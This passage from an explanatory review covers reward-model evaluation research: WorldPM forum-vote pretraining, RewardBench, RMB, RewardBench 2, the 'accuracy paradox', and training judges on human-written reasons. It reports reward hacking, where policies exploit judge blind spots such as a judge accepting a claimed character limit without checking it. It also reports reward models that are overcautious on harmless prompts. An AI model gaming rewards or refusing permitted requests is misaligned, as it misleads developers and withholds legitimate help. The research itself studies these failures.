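The improvement on planted flaws matters for reward hacking because a policy can exploit flaws that the reward model overlooks. But the tests are fixed, so they don't include answers from a policy that has learned to exploit this particular reward model.

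The team attributes the subjective results to style. Early in training, the reward model had 82% accuracy on validation pairs in which the chosen reply was longer and 57% on pairs in which it was shorter. The first figure then held steady while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data. The model had first learned that longer replies are usually better, and much of the remaining training taught it the exceptions. Scores on a test whose judges prefer long answers would not reflect this later improvement.

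To separate style from content, the team fitted a formula that predicts each test label from differences in score, length, and the use of lists, headings and bold text. With style controlled for, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on users' and annotators' labels, but did not quite beat it on GPT-4's labels. More training data still did not help.

The choice of test affected how long the 72-billion-parameter model appeared to keep improving. The team had it pick the best of 256 answers at different points in its training, and its picks grew shorter as training went on. On AlpacaEval, whose automatic judge simply chooses the better output, results peaked after 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose automatic judge is instructed to value concise answers, they kept improving until about 10 million.

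### Starting from forum votes

In practice, a developer would fine-tune WorldPM on ordinary preference data. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on preference datasets of three sizes, first without WorldPM and then with it. The figures include style control.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
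| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Chatbot Arena users (PPE) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

WorldPM helped most when there was little other data. With 800,000 pairs, the gains were mostly small, and results on one of the mathematics tests got worse. Harmlessness results got slightly worse with both larger datasets. The team suspects that WorldPM becomes too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those about weapons in a game.

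The team also used fine-tuned reward models to train a policy with GRPO. Starting the reward model from WorldPM raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on Alibaba's internal code test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. The creative writing gain suggests that forum votes can help with subjective work after fine-tuning, even though training on more of them didn't lower the loss on subjective tests. The paper does not report how accurate the reward model remained as the policy changed.

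### Biased tests or limited votes?

The flat subjective results could mean that the tests are poor. Their labels contain the noise and differences of taste described in the previous section, and noise can make loss rise even when a model's rankings stay the same. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and a model always favours the better answer. If it scores that answer 1 point higher on every pair, its loss is 0.56, but if it scores it 3 points higher, its loss is 0.80. Style bias also hid the larger model's advantage on two of the three sets of labels, where style control restored it.

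General overconfidence doesn't explain why more data failed to help, because the style-control formula rescales the scores, which removes the penalty for overconfidence, and the loss still didn't fall. Style control also made little difference on the trained annotators' labels, which had the strictest quality checks, and the loss on those labels didn't improve with more data either.

The alternative is that a model can learn only a limited amount from forum votes about what people want from an assistant. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs agreed with Chatbot Arena users 62.8% of the time. A model of the same size fine-tuned on the dataset of 800,000 ordinary preference pairs reached 65.5%, or 66.2% with style control. The users' labels therefore contain something learnable that the forum pairs lack, and it isn't just a preference for length and formatting.

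Other checks support this. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 62.9% on the same test. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences transfer between subjects, but it may also mean that models learn a few general habits from the forums early on, such as answering the question correctly. Pairs separated by one or two votes were about as useful as pairs separated by eleven or more. Removing pairs that another reward model ranked differently from the votes helped on Quora but made little difference on StackExchange, so noisy votes are probably not the main obstacle.

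Style bias is thus a good explanation for why the larger model showed no advantage, but the limits of forum votes better explain why more data had no effect. The team leaves the second question open because it could control only for length and formatting biases. The evidence still fits its practical advice that, on subjective questions, better ways of collecting and modelling preferences are likely to help more than another few million votes.

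## What accuracy scores and benchmarks miss

Most of the results so far use pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Developers used to measure it mainly on test sets from older preference datasets, where disagreement between labellers limits accuracy to 60–70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built the first common test, *RewardBench*, from pairs in which one answer is worse for a reason a person can verify, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact.

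RewardBench has 2,985 prompts in four sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and random guessing scores 50%. Many Chat pairs compare a strong language model's answer with a much weaker model's, so a reward model may pass them by recognising polished writing. In some Chat Hard pairs, the worse answer is well written but responds to a slightly different question. One 34-billion-parameter reward model got 96.9% of the Chat pairs right, but only 31.3% of one group of these harder pairs. A score that far below chance means the model's errors followed a pattern, which a policy could learn to exploit.

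Lambert and colleagues left open whether a high score leads to better results in RLHF. Seven months later, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that scores and RLHF results were negatively correlated among top reward models.

### RMB and the best-of-N test

In their work on RMB, released the same month, Zhou and colleagues (including Wang) suspected that such mismatches arose because test data covered too few situations and because picking the better of two answers is not quite what a reward model does in training. The team sorted real users' prompts into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, and collected answers from 14 language models. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed up to five features of a good answer, then scored every answer against that list from 1 to 5. The team then paired answers that had different scores, which produced over 18,000 pairs.

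RMB also has a best-of-N test. To pass an item, a reward model must rank the one winning response above all of the losing responses, of which there are at least two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best judge of helpfulness, scored 0.838 on pairs and 0.705 on best-of-N.

Much of that drop is expected because the judge has to get more comparisons right. A judge that gets 83.8% of pairs right, with independent errors, would rank the best response above two worse ones 70.2% of the time. On helpfulness, the two tests ranked the reward models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. The longer lists matter more on harmlessness, where the correlation was 0.65. GPT-4o's harmlessness score fell from 0.814 on pairs to 0.682 on the longer lists, and Claude's fell from 0.764 to 0.518.

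Zhou and colleagues also conclude that few reward models judge both helpfulness and harmlessness well, because the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57 among the top ten models. But those ten were chosen by their combined score, which tends to create a negative correlation, since a model that is weak on one goal makes the list only if it is strong on the other. When all 19 models are ranked by their best-of-N scores, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is about +0.55.

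The labels are GPT-4's choices, which limits what a high score can mean. On a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with those choices 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. Claude's score of 83.8% is higher than both rates, and some of the difference between top models may reflect how closely their preferences match GPT-4's.

The team tested RMB's predictive value by having each scalar reward model pick the best of five answers, then scoring the picks on three outside benchmarks. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results, and its best-of-N test generally correlated more strongly than its pairwise test. RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly. The check covered only scalar reward models, of which RMB's leaderboard has eight, and it didn't include reinforcement learning, which the team considered too slow and unstable. The results are therefore good evidence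 about choosing among a fixed set of answers, but not about training a policy that changes.

The team also tried giving more weight to test pairs that two large language models judged consistently. This did not improve the correlations, although voting had helped find bad training labels in Wang's earlier work. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the weighting made the test easier as well as less noisy.

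### RewardBench 2

Reward model benchmarks often reuse prompts from tests that developers later use to score their policies, which can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations with real users. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. The six domains include factual accuracy and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

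Another domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Ties tests for the fault in the Wimbledon example, where a reward model gave two correct champions very different scores.

Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop is because random guessing scores lower on the newer benchmark, but the models also struggled with precise instructions, where the best score was 66.3%.

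Malik and colleagues then had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results. The link was much weaker when 17 reward models were used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Among reward models that shared the policy's base model and training prompts, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. Some top scorers produced clearly worse policies because they came from a different base model or had trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues call accuracy a prerequisite for good RLHF, but "not sufficient", and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself.

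One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy, so the reward model only has to rank familiar kinds of answers. The 0.87 figure also comes from reward models of widely varying quality. A benchmark can separate bad reward models from decent ones but still not help much in choosing among the decent ones.

### Two safety scores that disagree

Two benchmarks can also disagree about the same reward model. For *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets. These are the results without the forum pre-training:

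| Training data | Number of pairs | RMB harmlessness | RewardBench Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 72.7 | 90.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 69.7 | 91.8 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 62.9 | 90.9 |

Between the first dataset and the last, the RewardBench score did not change but the RMB score fell by almost ten points, so a developer who looked only at RewardBench would miss the decline. The 72-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern.

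RewardBench and RMB define a safe answer differently. RewardBench mostly compares a refusal with harmful text or, for innocent prompts that contain alarming words, a proper answer with a needless refusal. RMB also includes pairs of harmless answers, where the better answer is the one that offers more guidance. A reward model that has learned only to tell refusing from complying would do well on RewardBench's comparisons and badly on these pairs.

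This doesn't prove that RMB was the better predictor of safety. Human annotators agreed with 89.1% of RewardBench's harmlessness labels but 78.0% of RMB's, so some of the fall may reflect disagreement with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues used these reward models to pick answers for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, but both benchmarks measure general quality, so the results don't show which training data would have produced the safer policy.

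### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

In one case from Wang's work on noisy labels, the reward model with the best validation score trained a worse policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality or completeness of long answers to factual questions, and varied the number of training steps to get models of different accuracy (from 49% to 69% on relevance, for example). They then used these reward models to train small T5 language models with PPO. On all three tasks, reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies.

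The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Other reward models judged the policies, and these judges were only 70% to 78% accurate. The most accurate reward models used in training were about as accurate as the judges, so the experiment provides little evidence about reward models that are accurate by ordinary standards. Extra training steps can also change how widely the scores spread, which Razin and colleagues found to matter separately from accuracy. The winning reward model's scores varied more than those of the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, as their theory would predict, but less on factuality.

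Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a better explanation of why accuracy can mislead. Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but the effect of an error on the policy depends on how often the policy writes the answer. In their simplest mathematical model, training pushes an answer up or down in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

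Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.46. Even with correct scores, the push towards the mediocre answer is about 260 times the push towards the best one. The policy soon produces the mediocre answer almost every time and then hardly improves. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training pushes the policy only towards the best answer, and the policy reaches it sooner.

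From this analysis, Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect:

- Scoring a bad answer above the best one is harmful and can lead to reward hacking.
- Giving a bad answer a middling score is also harmful if the policy writes it more often than the best answer, because training can stall there.
- A wrong score below the policy's average usually does no harm, unless the answer is actually one of the best.
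- A wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes has little effect.
- Scoring a common but mediocre answer too low can help.

The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, so the team also ran a practical test. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, repeated every run three times, and used a separate reward model's scores as the ground truth. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when all the worse answers score below the policy's average.

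The adjusted version usually predicted the policy's improvement better, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero. The team measured accuracy with the same prompts and source of truth they used for training, so unfamiliar test data can't explain the weak result. The trends were similar when a GPT model judged the policies.

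### Checking the reasons

Accuracy also ignores the reasons that a generative reward model gives for its verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues measure how many of the reasons people gave also appear in the model's list. They call this rationale consistency and compute it in four steps:

1. Take comparisons for which human experts wrote out their reasons, and have GPT-5 split these into separate, concrete points. The team kept comparisons with three to seven points.
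2. Have the generative reward model list five reasons in order of importance, then give its verdict.
3. Have another language model match the two lists, giving each match a score from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one on the other list, so a single vague remark can't earn credit for several human points.
4. Divide the total by the number of human points, and average over all the comparisons.

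In one comparison, a user asks for short advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters, that include the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. The human expert preferred answer B and made four points: A leaves out the name, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, while B omits the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B, but o3 made three of the expert's four points, for a score of 75%, and o3-mini made none. Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its neatly labelled options and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to add the heading without keeping to the limit.

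The best of the 19 language models tested matched only about 40% of the human points. o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The measure seems stable. Two matching models gave nearly identical scores, and the ranking of judges was similar on creative-writing comparisons from another group of annotators, with a correlation of 0.85.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe a model reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term originally described a more serious problem, in which a model strategically pretends to share its developers' goals during training. In these experiments o3-mini used a poor shortcut, and nothing in the results suggests that it was pretending.

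### Training on reasons

The team then trained two versions of the same generative reward model, which has 30 billion parameters. One earned a reward for the correct verdict alone. The other earned

reward = quality of the reasons × correctness of the verdict

so a wrong verdict earned nothing, however good the reasons. The quality score also favours putting matched reasons first. If there are four human points and the model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matches come third and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.18.

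Finally, the team used each reward model to train a policy. The first column of numbers gives the starting model's score where available. For consistency, the starting model is the untrained judge, and for Arena Hard it is the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | Verdict only | Reasons × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, same kind of data | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Consistency, new creative-writing data | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
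| Judge's accuracy on RM-Bench | – | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Judge's accuracy on JudgeBench | – | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Policy on Arena Hard, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Policy on Arena Hard, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, while training on reasons cut that share to almost zero. The two versions of the model earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer who tracked only that reward would not have noticed the reasons getting worse.

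A concurrent method, RM-NLHF (2026), also trains judges on people's written feedback. According to Wang and colleagues, however, it compares critiques by how similar they are in meaning instead of matching individual reasons.

### Do better reasons explain the better policy?

The seven-point gain in creative writing is well outside the reported margins of error, while the gain on hard prompts is not. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge fails to check. The advertisement example fits this explanation.

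But the second reward model was also more accurate, by 6.3 points on JudgeBench and 2.2 on RM-Bench. The policy receives only the reward that follows from the verdicts, not the written reasons, so better reasons can help it only by changing those verdicts. Training on reasons may have made the judge harder to fool, or more accurate in general. Comparing two judges with equal accuracy but different consistency would help separate these explanations, and the experiment doesn't include such a pair.

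A good list of reasons also doesn't prove that the reasons caused the verdict, because a model can pick a winner first and then write a plausible justification. When the team rewarded reasons without rewarding the verdict, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. A more direct check would be to fix a flaw the model had named and see whether its verdict changed.

The score also depends on which reasons the human expert wrote down. The model gets no credit for a valid reason that the expert left out, and a model limited to five reasons cannot fully match a list of seven. A consistency of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons were bad. The score would be easier to interpret alongside a second human expert's score on the same comparisons.

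Training on reasons raised consistency by 12.1 points on the kind of data it used, but by only 1.4 points on the creative-writing comparisons. Verdict-only training lowered consistency on those comparisons by 7.1 points, which accounts for most of the gap between the two judges. Extending the method to more kinds of writing would require more human-written reasons, because Wang and colleagues do not think current models match human reasons well enough to supply them.
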